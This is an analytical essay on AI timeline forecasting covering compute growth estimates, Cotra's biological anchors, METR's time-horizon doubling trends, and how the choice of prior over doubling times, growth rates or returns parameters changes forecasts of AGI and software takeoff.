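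*Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* describes a debate between Ege Erdil and Barnett. Barnett expected AI to become good at acting independently much as it had become good at games, language and mathematics. Erdil replied that those advances had relied on compute growing by nine orders of magnitude in a decade, and that developers may not be able to sustain such growth. Aschenbrenner shares this premise. Fast growth makes this decade unusually likely to produce AGI, but the coming slowdown means that anyone who thinks AGI requires far more compute than we have now should expect a very long wait.

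The slowdown might not happen. 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?* suggests that AI could help researchers make three to five years of algorithmic progress in under a year. Effective compute could then keep growing quickly after spending levelled off, and later years would get more probability. Or compute might not be the main obstacle. Aschenbrenner himself thinks that developers could run short of training data, in which case more compute would not bring AGI closer at the same rate.

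### Physical and effective compute

Aschenbrenner counts effective compute, which includes gains from better algorithms, while *physical compute* is the number of operations the computers perform. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander uses Epoch AI's figures of 3.6x a year for physical compute and 10.7x for effective compute. Crox, also relying on Epoch AI, gives 4–5x and about 12x. Both attribute about 3x a year to algorithms, as does Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*.

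| Growth in compute | Orders of magnitude a year | Share of 20 orders of magnitude in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6x, physical | 0.56 | 28% |
| 4–5x, physical | 0.60–0.70 | 30–35% |
| 10.7x, effective | 1.03 | 51% |
| 12x, effective | 1.08 | 54% |

The two sets of figures lead to similar forecasts, but including algorithms nearly doubles the probability. A forecaster can use physical compute and still allow for better algorithms by lowering the requirement each year. If algorithms improve threefold a year, the requirement falls by 4.8 orders of magnitude in ten years, which has the same effect as raising compute by that amount. The 28% is right only for someone who expects algorithms not to improve, or who doubts that their improvement brings AGI closer.

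### Cotra's biological anchors

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, carried out the whole conversion from compute to dates in a draft report for Open Philanthropy. She asked when developers could afford to train a single model with transformative effects, using the human brain as a guide to how much compute this would take. For the estimates to which she gave most weight, she used the formula

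training compute = F × H × KP^α

F is the computation a model performs to process as much data as a person does in one second. Her central estimate for F was about 10^16 operations, ten times her figure for the brain. P is the number of parameters, about 3 × 10^14, and KP^α is the number of rounds of feedback the model needs. H is the *effective horizon length*, roughly how many seconds of data are needed to tell whether a change to the model helped.

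Cotra called H her biggest source of uncertainty and considered any value from one second to several years plausible. Because H multiplies everything else, raising it from one second to a billion seconds raises the requirement by nine orders of magnitude. She divided this range into three bands and made H log-uniform within each. Epoch AI summarizes these estimates and the others, all of which assume 2020 algorithms.

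| Basis of the estimate | Median requirement (operations) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Brain computation from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, H up to 1,000 seconds | 10^32 | 15% |
| As many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, H from 10^3 to 10^6 seconds | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, H from 10^6 to 10^9 seconds | 10^37 | 20% |
| All nervous systems during evolution | 10^41 | 10% |
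| More than any of these | – | 10% |

Cotra then forecast how quickly developers would reach these amounts. She expected spending to rise rapidly until 2025, then double every two years until it reached 1% of the largest economy's output. She also expected the price of computation to halve about every 2.5 years and algorithmic efficiency to double every two to three years. Together these rates multiply effective compute by about 2.5 (0.39 orders of magnitude) each year. Her forecast gave a probability of about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050.

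A rough calculation shows how much the growth rate matters. Alexander estimates that AGI needs about twelve orders of magnitude more compute than the largest models of 2020. If compute grows by 0.39 orders of magnitude a year, developers would get there in 31 years, by 2051. If it grows 10.7x a year, or about 1.03 orders of magnitude, they would get there in less than 12 years, by 2032. The 2051 date is close to Cotra's median, even though the calculation ignores the faster early growth and later limits in her forecast.

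### The 2022 revision

Two years later, in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra moved her median to about 2040. She now thought that AI able to automate most AI research would be enough, since it could speed up the remaining work. She also found that a dollar had bought nearly ten times as much computation in 2020 as she had estimated. At a growth rate of 0.39 orders of magnitude a year, that mistake had made every date about two and a half years too late. An error in the growth rate matters more, because its effect grows over time.

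Her new probabilities were 10% by 2026, 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 50% by 2040. Some readers objected that the yearly probability from 2026 to 2030 was only about half what it had been before 2026. Another reader suggested that compute growth might reach its limits before 2026, which would justify more probability in the earlier years. That could explain the drop, but not why the yearly probability rises to more than 3% after 2030. The rise would require compute growth to recover or something other than compute to matter more.

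### What the 2026 reassessment found

By 2026 Alexander thought a median in the 2050s was no longer plausible, although he credits Cotra with predicting that more compute would drive progress. He thinks she went wrong mainly by underestimating algorithmic progress. She had expected algorithms to improve by about 30% a year, but Epoch AI found they had improved by 200%.

Cotra had relied mostly on the image-recognition result that Davidson also used, in which the required computation halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress towards transformative AI because researchers can directly optimize performance on a narrow test but can't yet do so for a transformative model. Without this adjustment she would have used about 1.7x a year, still well below 3x, so most of the error came from the measurement. Alexander explains that matching a 2012 image classifier had become easy, with few improvements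 left to find, while frontier AI still had many. Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other main component of her model.

How much of the error came from algorithms depends on the forecast used for comparison. Alexander says that Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6x a year. That is 0.47 orders of magnitude a year below 10.7x, and algorithms account for about three-quarters of the gap. But the rates Cotra assumed after 2025 give only 2.5x, which is also Crox's figure for Davidson's 2023 model of economic automation. If 2.5x is the baseline, algorithms account for a little over half of the gap, and faster growth in physical compute accounts for the rest.

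Alexander also writes that Davidson's model predicts AGI in 2030 once Crox puts in Epoch AI's numbers. Crox himself attributes less of this result to the growth figures, which under cautious assumptions move full automation of the economy only from 2040 to late 2034. He also assumed that the AI of 2024 could already automate 2.5% of AI research tasks. This lowers the requirement from 10^36 operations to 2 × 10^32 and on its own moves the date to 2032. The two changes together give late 2028, and Crox's average over several scenarios is 2030. In this model the requirement matters at least as much as the growth rate, and Crox admits that his 2.5% is hard to support with data.

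Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organization Apollo Research, had already criticized Cotra's model as overconfident because it used single values for quantities such as the rate of algorithmic progress. Cotra's distribution for the compute requirement spanned many orders of magnitude, but the model included much less uncertainty about how quickly developers would cross them. Alexander agrees that a range of growth rates might have given more probability to early dates.

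### Why effective compute is hard to measure

Effective compute depends on how many operations old algorithms need compared with current ones, and this ratio can differ from one result to another. If a new method needs only C^0.9 operations where the old one needed C, it saves a factor of 100 on a task that used to take 10^20 operations and a factor of 1,000 on one that used to take 10^30.

Real gains vary in a similar way. Aschenbrenner notes that one improvement in training was worth 3x at about the scale of GPT-3 and more at larger scales. On mathematics and reasoning problems, letting a model reason step by step can be worth more than 10x in compute. Human raters liked a small model trained on human feedback as much as a model more than 100 times larger without that training, but this does not mean that the small model had as much knowledge. Aschenbrenner thinks such gains are about as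 important as those from compute and more efficient training, but finds them hard to put on the same scale. His estimate of 5 orders of magnitude in four years leaves them out.

Forecasters also have to guess how far a measured rate of progress applies to AGI. For its 2023 forecast, Epoch AI multiplied the rate in computer vision by a factor from an internal poll, with a median of about two-thirds. Like Cotra, the people polled expected slower progress towards transformative AI than on image recognition.

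Ho and colleagues (2024 and December 2025) and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's Technical Governance Team (December 2025) give estimates from about 3x to about 60x a year. The table combines several rates with physical growth of 3.6x.

| Algorithmic progress a year | Effective compute a year | Share of 20 orders of magnitude in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3x | 4.7x | 34% |
| 3x | 10.7x | 51% |
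| 10x | 36x | 78% |
| 60x | 216x | 100%, after 8.6 years |

The choice of rate also affects the requirement, so the last row does not show that AGI is less than nine years away. Suppose AGI would take 10^33 operations with the algorithms of 2025. With the algorithms of 2020, it would have taken about 2 × 10^35 operations if algorithms improved 3x a year between those dates, or about 8 × 10^41 if they improved 60x a year. A forecaster who switches to the higher rate but keeps the same limits in effect assumes that AGI needs far less compute today than they previously thought.

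The ratio may not exist if the old algorithms could never have produced the result with any amount of compute. Cotra considered breakthroughs of this kind separately from steady improvement. Yudkowsky expected a new approach that nobody could express as a multiple of existing compute. Alexander thinks no such change had happened by 2026, although he counts the reasoning methods introduced around 2024 as a smaller break in the trend.

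Physical compute is easier to define, because it depends only on the computers and how long they run. But the physical compute that AGI requires falls as algorithms improve, and a forecaster needs the same disputed estimates of algorithmic progress to predict how fast.

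## Doubling times or growth rates

Forecasts of AGI also depend on how fast AI improves. A forecaster can describe the same speed as a doubling time of four months or as a growth rate of three doublings a year. But to spread probability evenly over a range of speeds, the forecaster first has to choose one of these two variables.

### Between 2 and 12 months

Suppose a forecaster knows only that some measure of AI capability doubles every 2 to 12 months, which is the same as 1 to 6 times a year, and wants the probability that the doubling time is 4 months or less.

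If the doubling time is uniform, the probability that it is at most 4 months is (4 − 2)/(12 − 2), or 20%. A doubling time of at most 4 months is a growth rate of at least three doublings a year, so if the growth rate is uniform, the probability is (6 − 3)/(6 − 1), or 60%. As with climate sensitivity and the feedback parameter, a log-uniform prior gives the same answer for both variables, ln(4/2)/ln(12/2), or 39%.

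These differences also affect predicted dates. Ten doublings multiply a quantity by 1,024, which would take an AI system's time horizon from one-hour tasks to projects that take a skilled person about six months of full-time work. The table is for a constant doubling time.

| Uniform prior on | Doubling time of 4 months or less | Median wait for ten doublings | Ten doublings within two years |
|---|---|---|---|
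| Doubling time | 20% | 70 months | 4% |
| Logarithm of either | 39% | 49 months | 10% |
| Growth rate | 60% | 34 months | 20% |

The limits of the range matter too, and each prior is sensitive to a different one.

| Range of doubling times | Uniform doubling time | Log-uniform | Uniform growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 12 months | 20% | 39% | 60% |
| 2 to 24 months | 9% | 28% | 55% |
| 1 to 12 months | 27% | 56% | 82% |

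A forecaster who is uniform over doubling times has to think hard about how slow progress could be, because raising the upper limit adds a wide range of long doubling times. The same range covers only half a doubling per year when expressed as growth rates. A forecaster who is uniform over growth rates has to worry more about how fast progress could be.

Two people with the same prior can summarize it in ways that seem to conflict. If the doubling time is uniform between 2 and 12 months, its average is 7 months, but the average growth rate is 2.15 doublings a year, or one every 5.6 months. Medians do not have this problem, because the median doubling time and the median growth rate describe the same speed.

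### METR's trend

METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, estimates time horizons by giving AI models software tasks and comparing the results with how long the tasks take skilled people. It then fits an exponential trend to the horizons against the models' release dates, which assumes a constant doubling time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defends the exponential trend on the grounds that linear and hyperbolic curves fit the models released between 2019 and March 2025 much worse.

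In January, METR (2026) published *Time Horizon 1.1*, which enlarged the set of tasks from 170 to 228 and re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models. The doubling time was 88.6 days for models released since 2024, 130.8 days for models since 2023, and 196.5 days for models since 2019. The last figure uses older estimates for the earliest models.

Someone who cannot decide between the recent trend and the long one might average them. The average of their doubling times, 88.6 and 196.5 days, is 143 days. But as growth rates, the same trends are 4.12 and 1.86 doublings a year, which average 2.99, or one doubling every 122 days. Ten doublings would take 3.9 years at the first average and 3.3 years at the second.

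Each average is right for a different question. If the two trends are equally likely to continue, the average wait for ten doublings is 1,426 days, which matches a doubling time of 143 days. The average number of doublings in the coming year is 2.99, which matches a doubling time of 122 days. But the forecaster believes that ten doublings will take either 2.4 years or 5.4 years, and neither average describes that belief very well. The two trends also share all the models since 2024, so they are not independent estimates.

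The same ambiguity can affect a simple comparison. METR's previous set of tasks gave a doubling time of 165 days since 2023, and the new set gives 131 days. METR describes this change as 20% more rapid progress. The doubling time is 21% shorter, but the growth rate is 26% higher.

METR gives a range of 107 to 161 days for its estimate of the doubling time since 2023. If we treat this as a 95% interval and the error in the growth rate as normally distributed, we can update the three priors from the example. The probability of a doubling time of 4 months or less falls from 20% to 18% with a prior uniform in doubling time, from 39% to 21% with a log-uniform prior, and from 60% to 24% with a prior uniform in growth rate. So a few years of measurements remove most of the disagreement between the priors, as long as the forecaster trusts this trend.

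Choosing another starting year has a larger effect. The trend since 2024 has a doubling time of 2.9 months and the trend since 2019 has one of 6.5 months, so they fall on opposite sides of the 4-month line.

The choice of tasks also affects the trend. On the new tasks, METR's horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. Lowering the early estimates and raising the recent ones makes the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty.

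Later estimates of the doubling time since 2023 are similar. The newsletter *AGI Progress Journal* quotes 122.6 days, with a range of 99.6 to 149.1, from METR's tracker after the update of 20 February 2026. In November, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to include uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons were much less stable. For instance, counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%.

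Doubling times can be this stable because they depend on the ratios between horizons. If METR had overestimated the length of every task twofold, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time would be the same. A percentage error that grows with task length would change the doubling time. ErnestScribbler suspects that METR introduced such an error by giving harder tasks to more skilled people, but could not test this without more data.

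METR (2026) warned in a note on the limitations of time horizons that many people overstate the precision of its measurements. Since May 2026 its tracker has carried a warning that values above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that METR's evaluations show capabilities relevant to AI R&D are getting harder to measure. Progress on real work may also be slower than the trend suggests. According to *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the length of research task that AI completes 80% of the time inside OpenAI grew far more slowly from June to October than an extrapolation of METR's chart implies.

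### A penalty that depended on the variable

METR puts no prior on the doubling time, but until March 2026 its calculation of the horizons contained something very like a prior, whose effect depended on the choice of variable.

For each AI model, METR fits a curve to the probability of success on tasks of different lengths:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β is the steepness of the curve. If the curve is steep, the model reliably completes tasks somewhat shorter than h and usually fails on somewhat longer ones. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), which is a quarter of h if β is 1 and about a tenth of h if β is 0.6.

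METR (2026) explains in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* that its software had been subtracting a penalty proportional to β² from the log-likelihood. The penalty pulled every curve's steepness towards zero, much as a normal prior on β centred on zero would have done. The curves came out too shallow, which raised the 50% horizons of the strongest models. Removing the penalty lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

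METR could just as well have described each curve by its width, 1/β. A penalty on the square of the width would have favoured steeper curves. The unit also matters. With logarithms to base 2 instead of natural logarithms, the same curve has a β about 0.69 times as large, so the same penalty formula would have been less than half as strong.

A 20% cut has little effect on the long trend, because it removes only about a third of a doubling and the time horizon doubled nearly eight times between the first GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026. Over six months with only two doublings, the same cut would lengthen the doubling time by almost a fifth.

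METR then pulled each model's steepness towards the average for all models instead of towards zero. The stronger the pull, the better the curves predicted results on groups of tasks left out of the fit. A single steepness shared by every model gave the best predictions of all the methods METR compared. Using it would lower the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to a little over 8.

Comparing how well priors predict is a good way to choose between them, because it doesn't depend on which variable seems natural. It works for steepness because METR has results for many models, each on many tasks. The overall trend has only one doubling time, or one for each period, so this method can't test priors on doubling times.

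### The lognormals in AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, came with a model of when AI would surpass the best human programmers. Part of the model estimated how long the remaining improvements would take once AI reached the top score on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. The modellers gave the doubling time from that point a *lognormal* distribution, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve, with a 10th percentile of 0.5 months and a 90th percentile of 18 months.

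The median of a lognormal is halfway between these percentiles on a logarithmic scale, at √(0.5 × 18), or 3 months. The standard deviation of the natural logarithm is

σ = ln(18/0.5) / (2 × 1.28) = 1.40

and the average doubling time is 3 × e^(σ²/2), or 8 months. The average growth rate is (1/3) × e^(σ²/2), or 0.89 doublings a month, which is one doubling every 1.1 months. One distribution therefore has an average doubling time of 8 months and an average growth rate seven times as fast as that seems to imply.

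The gap comes from the width of the distribution, because a small chance of doublings every few days dominates the average growth rate, while a small chance of doublings every few years dominates the average doubling time. The modellers' choice to write the distribution in terms of doubling times did not cause it. The reciprocal of a lognormal quantity is also lognormal, so they could have expressed exactly the same belief in terms of the growth rate.

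In an online discussion of the model, a critic called the lognormal inappropriate for doubling times because it gives too much probability to extremely short ones. The critic preferred an *inverse Gaussian*, the distribution of the time a steadily drifting but randomly fluctuating quantity takes to first reach a given level. This is appealing because the time is a doubling time if the level is twice the starting value.

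One of the modellers asked how much this mattered, having plotted the lognormal against an inverse Gaussian with the same mean and variance. The two looked very similar, but the plot was for a different doubling time in the model, with a median of about 4.7 months and a much narrower spread. The critic replied that only the wider distribution was a problem, but reported that its matched inverse Gaussian also had similar 10th and 90th percentiles, at 0.44 and 18.7 months compared with the lognormal's 0.5 and 18.

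| Wider distribution | Lognormal | Matched inverse Gaussian |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling time under 3 days | 0.7% | 0.03% |
| Under half a month | 10% | 12% |
| Under one month | 22% | 29% |
| Median | 3.0 months | 2.1 months |

The critic is right about doublings that take less than three days, which the lognormal makes about 20 times as probable as a matched inverse Gaussian does. But the lognormal gives a lower probability to doublings that take less than a month, and replacing it with the inverse Gaussian would make the typical forecast faster.

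The critic had a better argument about the width. An inverse Gaussian has two parameters, its mean and a shape parameter, which is larger when the distribution is narrower. According to a paper on growth processes that the critic cited, the mean divided by the shape parameter should be well below 2/ln 2, or about 2.9. For the wider distribution, the ratio is 6.1. The critic concluded that the modellers' fast forecasts came mainly from their own uncertainty, because so much of the distribution lay far below its mean.

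Reducing the spread confirms that the width of the distribution matters much more than its shape. If the average doubling time stays at 8 months but the standard deviation falls from about 20 months to 8, the median of the inverse Gaussian rises to 5.4 months and its 10th percentile to 1.9 months. A lognormal with the same mean and standard deviation has a median of 5.6 months and the same 10th percentile, so the shape makes almost no difference.

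The modellers intended the switch from the narrower distribution to the wider one as a speed-up. The critic also noticed that it lowers the median doubling time from 4.7 to 3 months and the 10th percentile from 2.5 to 0.5, but raises the average from 5.4 to 8. Whether the model sped up therefore depends on which of these statistics is used. The critic thought the forecast would be more believable if the modellers trimmed the fastest cases and kept a similar median.

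The distributions predate the modellers' latest forecasts. *Quickly, There's No Time* discusses an update to the AI Futures Project's timelines from November 2026. The original model also let successive doublings get shorter, which is a separate source of fast forecasts.

### The case for orders of magnitude a year

Epoch AI debated for months how to report growth. One of its researchers argued publicly for using orders of magnitude per year and called doubling times a terrible metric, mainly because they are hard to combine.

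In the researcher's example, spending on training runs doubles every 0.6 years and the computation a dollar buys doubles every 2.5 years. Training compute is the product of the two, so its doubling time is

1 / (1/0.6 + 1/2.5) = 0.48 years

Few people can do this calculation in their heads, but it becomes addition when the rates are in orders of magnitude. The two rates are then 0.50 and 0.12 a year, so training compute grows by 0.62 a year. If hardware contributes 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, spending 0.1 and algorithms 0.5, effective compute grows by one order of magnitude a year and takes five years to go from 10^25 to 10^30. If algorithms stopped improving, the rate would halve and the same increase would take ten years.

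Percentages add in this way only when they are small. If two quantities each grow by 3% a year, their product grows by 6.1%, but if each grows by 100%, their product grows by 300%. The researcher had also met people who thought a 200% increase meant a doubling, when it means a tripling.

Another complaint was that doubling times exaggerate noise. Some of Epoch AI's estimates ranged from days to years, and its staff at first thought these estimates had to be wrong.

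Suppose an AI system's time horizon doubles every 100 days, and someone estimates the trend from two models released six months apart. The horizon should double 1.8 times in that period. If measurement error makes the ratio between the two horizons too high or too low by a factor of two, the estimate becomes 2.8 or 0.8 doublings. The estimated growth rate is then too high or too low by two doublings a year, while the estimated doubling time is either 65 days, which is 35 too short, or 220 days, which is 120 too long. METR says that its choice of tasks often makes individual horizons uncertain by about a factor of two, although errors in two models' horizons may partly cancel because both attempt the same tasks. This is a reason for caution about the *AGI Progress Journal* estimate of 45.5 days for a recent six-month period, when its own trend since 2024 gave 100 days.

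Those who replied mostly agreed that growth per unit of time is easier to work with than time per unit of growth, but they preferred other units. One favoured doublings per year, because "doubling" is an ordinary word and few people have a sense of how much 0.1 orders of magnitude is (26% growth). Another suggested giving the growth factors per year and per decade together, such as 1.4x and 29x, to show how growth compounds.

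The researcher accepted that the public would understand factors better, and Epoch AI already used them by default, but the researcher still thought that logarithms encourage a better way of thinking. Saying that GPT-4 used 100 times as much compute as GPT-3 suggests that it should be 100 times better, whereas "two orders of magnitude" gives a more accurate impression of the improvement to expect.

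### Convenient units and suitable priors

These arguments are mostly about communication, and a unit that is easy to report may be a poor variable for a prior. Doublings a year and orders of magnitude a year differ only by a constant factor, so the choice between them is a matter of convenience.

A uniform prior on the factor of increase gives a different probability from a uniform prior on the growth rate. In the example with doubling times of 2 to 12 months, the quantity grows by a factor of between 2 and 64 in a year, and a doubling time of 4 months or less corresponds to a factor of at least 8. If the yearly factor is uniform, the probability of such a doubling time is (64 − 8)/(64 − 2), or 90%, compared with 60% if the growth rate is uniform. The answer also depends on the reporting period. It is 63% if the monthly factor is uniform, and almost exactly 100% if the factor per decade is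 uniform. Adopting Epoch AI's default unit for its clarity therefore doesn't justify spreading probability evenly over it.

A more serious reason to put priors on rates is that growth rates add. If a forecaster has separate evidence about spending, hardware and algorithms, it makes sense to put a prior on the growth rate of each and add the rates, as Sherwood and colleagues did with climate feedbacks. But the sum of independent, uniformly distributed rates is not uniform. If growth has two independent parts, each uniform between 0.5 and 3 doublings a year, the total lies between 1 and 6, but the probability that it is at least 3 is 68%, compared with 60% under a uniform prior on the total. And for time horizons, nobody has identified parts that researchers can measure separately and add up.

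A growth rate can also represent stagnation, because it can be zero or negative. A quantity that stops growing has no finite doubling time, so a forecaster with a uniform prior over doubling times, or over their logarithm, has to handle stagnation separately.

The fact that doubling times are sensitive to noise does not alone show what anyone should believe before measuring. The Jeffreys rule connects measurement to prior belief. METR knows each model's release date but is uncertain about the model's horizon. If the typical error in the logarithm of the horizon is the same for every model, a fitted line measures the growth rate equally precisely whether growth is fast or slow. The Jeffreys prior is then uniform over the growth rate. If researchers instead chose horizons in advance and estimated the date when AI reached each one, with the same typical error in every date, the Jeffreys prior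 would be uniform over the doubling time. In the 2-to-12-month example, the first procedure gives 60% and the second 20%, although AI would be progressing at the same speed in both cases.

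## Feedback strength in takeoff models

A constant growth rate is a reasonable first assumption while people do most AI research. Once AI systems do the research, each improvement makes them better at finding the next one, so progress may speed up. But improvements also get harder to find, which slows progress. Takeoff models need a number for the balance between these effects.

### The returns parameter

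*Software efficiency* is the amount of AI work that a fixed stock of computers can do. The *returns parameter*, r, is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. If r is 2, doubling the total amount of research ever done makes software four times as efficient.

In the basic model, AI does all the research and the stock of computers stays the same. Doubling software efficiency then doubles the amount of research done each month. But it also takes 2^(1/r) times as much new research to double efficiency again as it took the last time. The next doubling therefore takes

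d = 2^(1/r) / 2

times as long as the last one. If r is 2, it needs 1.41 times as much research and takes 0.71 times as long. If r is 0.5, it needs four times as much research and takes twice as long. When r is exactly 1, the two effects cancel and growth is exponential. Progress accelerates if r is above 1. If r is below 1, software keeps improving, but its growth rate falls towards zero.

Suppose a forecaster knows only that r is between 0.4 and 3.6.

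| Uniform prior on | Probability of acceleration | Median r |
|---|---|---|
| r | 81% | 2.0 |
| Logarithm of r | 58% | 1.2 |
| 1/r | 32% | 0.72 |
| d, the length of each doubling relative to the last | 18% | 0.56 |

Each of these variables has a plain meaning. 1/r is the number of times research input has to double for software efficiency to double once, so it measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Someone who tracked the dates of successive doublings would observe d directly.

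The threshold also depends on what counts as research input. Thomas Kwa's forecasting model, described in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), combines labour and computing power into a single measure of research output. Kwa puts his prior on β, the number of doublings of cumulative research output needed to double efficiency, with a range from 0.3 to 1. The value of r for research output is 1/β, so it ranges from 1 to 3.3 and is never below the threshold.

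But doubling labour alone doesn't double research output in this model, because researchers also need computers for their experiments. It multiplies output by 2^α, and Kwa's ranges imply that α is at most 0.35. If AI did all the research on a fixed stock of computers, progress would accelerate only if α were greater than β, which is possible only near the extremes of both ranges. Kwa's forecast of rapid progress doesn't depend on this acceleration, because he also expects developers to keep adding computers.

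### Starting speed and distance to the limits

The returns parameter does not determine how quickly progress starts or where it stops. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) therefore also needs estimates of how much automation speeds up research at first and how far software is from its limits. The next table uses the basic model and assumes that the first doubling takes one month.

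| r | 100-fold gain | 100,000-fold gain | Ten-billion-fold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 11 months | 89 months | 139 years |
| 1.0 | 7 months | 17 months | 33 months |
| 1.2 | 5 months | 8 months | 9 months |

If software can improve only 100-fold, it matters little whether r is slightly above or slightly below 1. The difference becomes decisive when software can improve far more than that before reaching its limits.

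The starting speed can also be described by either of two reciprocal quantities, the speed-up from automation or the length of the first doubling. Suppose that software efficiency would double every eight months without automation, close to Epoch AI's estimate of threefold yearly progress, and that automation makes this between 2 and 32 times faster. If the speed-up is uniform, its median is 17x and the first doubling takes two weeks. If the length of the first doubling is uniform, its median is just over two months. A log-uniform prior on either quantity gives a median of one month for the first doubling. All the times in the table are proportional to that length, so the choice of which quantity to treat as uniform can change a forecast by a factor of more than four.

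*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* bases its estimates of the limits on one author's interviews about how far AI could surpass the efficiency of the human brain, which other people then reviewed. In an online discussion, that author called the estimates especially speculative and accepted that a critic could fairly want a much wider range, which would give more probability to dramatic explosions. In the basic model, a wider range mostly affects the size of an explosion. With r at 1.2, moving the limit from a 100,000-fold gain to a ten-billion-fold gain adds only about a month.

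According to the AI Futures Project, Davidson and Houlden rely mainly on trends in how efficiently AI reaches a given level of performance. The project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) instead measures feedback by estimating *research taste*, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. In the model's fastest takeoffs, better taste alone is enough to make each doubling of capabilities shorter than the last. This happens if research taste doubles more than β times for each doubling of effective compute, where β again measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. The ratio of taste doublings to β therefore has a threshold at 1, as r does.

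With the settings of Eli Lifland, one of the model's developers, the probability of crossing that threshold is 38%. Yet half of the simulations go from full automation of coding to superintelligence within about five years, so some do so without crossing it. Unlike the basic model, this one includes growth in computing power. Lifland's settings gave a 26% chance of going from full automation of coding to superintelligence in less than a year and a 43% chance of doing so in less than three. He raised these to 30% and 60%, partly because the model leaves out AI's effect on chip production and the wider economy. His 17-point increase for three years is about as large as the gap between a uniform and a log-uniform prior on r.

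### Doublings that keep getting shorter

Some forecasters choose d directly. If the first doubling takes time T and each later one takes a fraction d of the time before it, then all the doublings together take

T(1 + d + d² + …) = T / (1 − d)

When d is below 1, infinitely many doublings take a finite total time. If the first doubling takes 4 months and d is 0.9, the quantity becomes infinite after 40 months.

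The time to the limit is very sensitive to d when d is close to 1. If d is between 0.8 and 0.98, the limit comes after 5 to 50 times the length of the first doubling.

| Uniform prior on | Median time to the limit | Limit within five years |
|---|---|---|
| d | 36 months | 74% |
| Logarithm of 1 − d | 63 months | 48% |
| 1/(1 − d) | 110 months | 22% |

A forecaster who thinks about the percentage by which each doubling shrinks will probably find the first prior natural, while one who thinks about the date of the limit will probably prefer the last. Their median dates differ by more than six years, even though both accept the same range for d.

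One version of the AI 2027 timelines model included a curve in which each doubling of the time horizon took 10% less time than the one before. The curve started with an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes and a first doubling of about 4.5 months. The modellers gave it a weight of 40–45% and gave most of the remaining weight to ordinary exponential growth. They added the effect of AI on the pace of research separately, so the shortening doubling times did not represent that feedback.

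In a 2025 critique of the model, a computational physicist objected that the modellers had given little reason for choosing this curve and had fixed d at 0.9 without any uncertainty. The curve reaches infinity after 45 months whatever the starting time horizon. When a reader changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the full simulation still gave a median date of 2035 for superhuman coders.

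The modellers answered that a lower starting horizon should also mean a longer first doubling, because the difficulty of a doubling depends on how capable AI already is. This is a good answer. Going from 15 nanoseconds to 15 minutes takes about 36 doublings. If the doubling that starts at 15 minutes takes 4.5 months, the one that starts at 15 nanoseconds must take about 16 years, which puts the limit 163 years away instead of less than four.

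The two sides also disagreed about whether an infinite time horizon makes sense. The critic noted that, near the limit, the horizon would rise from 1,000 to 10,000 years of work in about five weeks, although computing power, data and staff would hardly change. He thought an AI with a 1,000-year horizon would already be superintelligent. The modellers replied that time horizon measures AI against people, so an AI that is better than people at tasks of every length has an infinite horizon, even if some tasks remain too hard for it. If developers can build such an AI with a finite amount of effective compute, the horizon must eventually grow faster than exponentially.

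That argument doesn't determine when growth becomes faster than exponential, or by how much. The modellers also argued that long projects depend heavily on planning and noticing mistakes, and that these skills carry over between projects better than specialized knowledge does. Lifland guessed that doublings become much easier once tasks reach a length between a few weeks and a few months. He admitted that a constant d shortens the early doublings too much compared with this guess.

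Past data can't yet show how strong the feedback is. The critic fitted two curves to METR's time-horizon measurements, each with three adjustable numbers, and they fitted almost equally well. One gave an infinite horizon by 2030, while the other gave a horizon of a few months.

The modellers paid the critic $500 for finding mistakes, but they rejected most of his criticisms. Corrections prompted by him and another reviewer, plus a few the modellers made on their own, moved the median date for a superhuman coder in one version of the model from August 2027 to November 2029. The modellers also decided that they had given faster-than-exponential growth too little weight.

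In the later AI Futures Model, d applies to effective compute instead of time. Each doubling of the time horizon takes d times as many orders of magnitude of effective compute as the one before. The modellers' median for d is 0.92. Setting d to 1 makes the time horizon grow exponentially with the logarithm of effective compute. METR reports that changing d alone could move the date of full coding automation from 2028 to 2049. A user who set d to 1 in the December 2025 version got 2042.

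A rough calculation shows why the effect is so large. The model's median assumption is that full coding automation requires a time horizon of about 125 years of working time, which is 18 doublings from one hour. With d at 1, those doublings take 18 times as much growth in log compute as the first doubling alone, compared with only 9.7 times as much with d at 0.92. If growth in compute slows around 2030, the extra orders of magnitude of compute can take decades.

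### The automated share of research

Kwa thinks time horizon is too poorly defined to determine d, so he left it out of his model. He forecasts f, the share of AI research tasks that AI can do, by way of its log odds, or *logit*. He assumes that the logit rises in a straight line with the logarithm of effective compute, E:

ln( f / (1 − f) ) = v (ln E − ln E₅₀)

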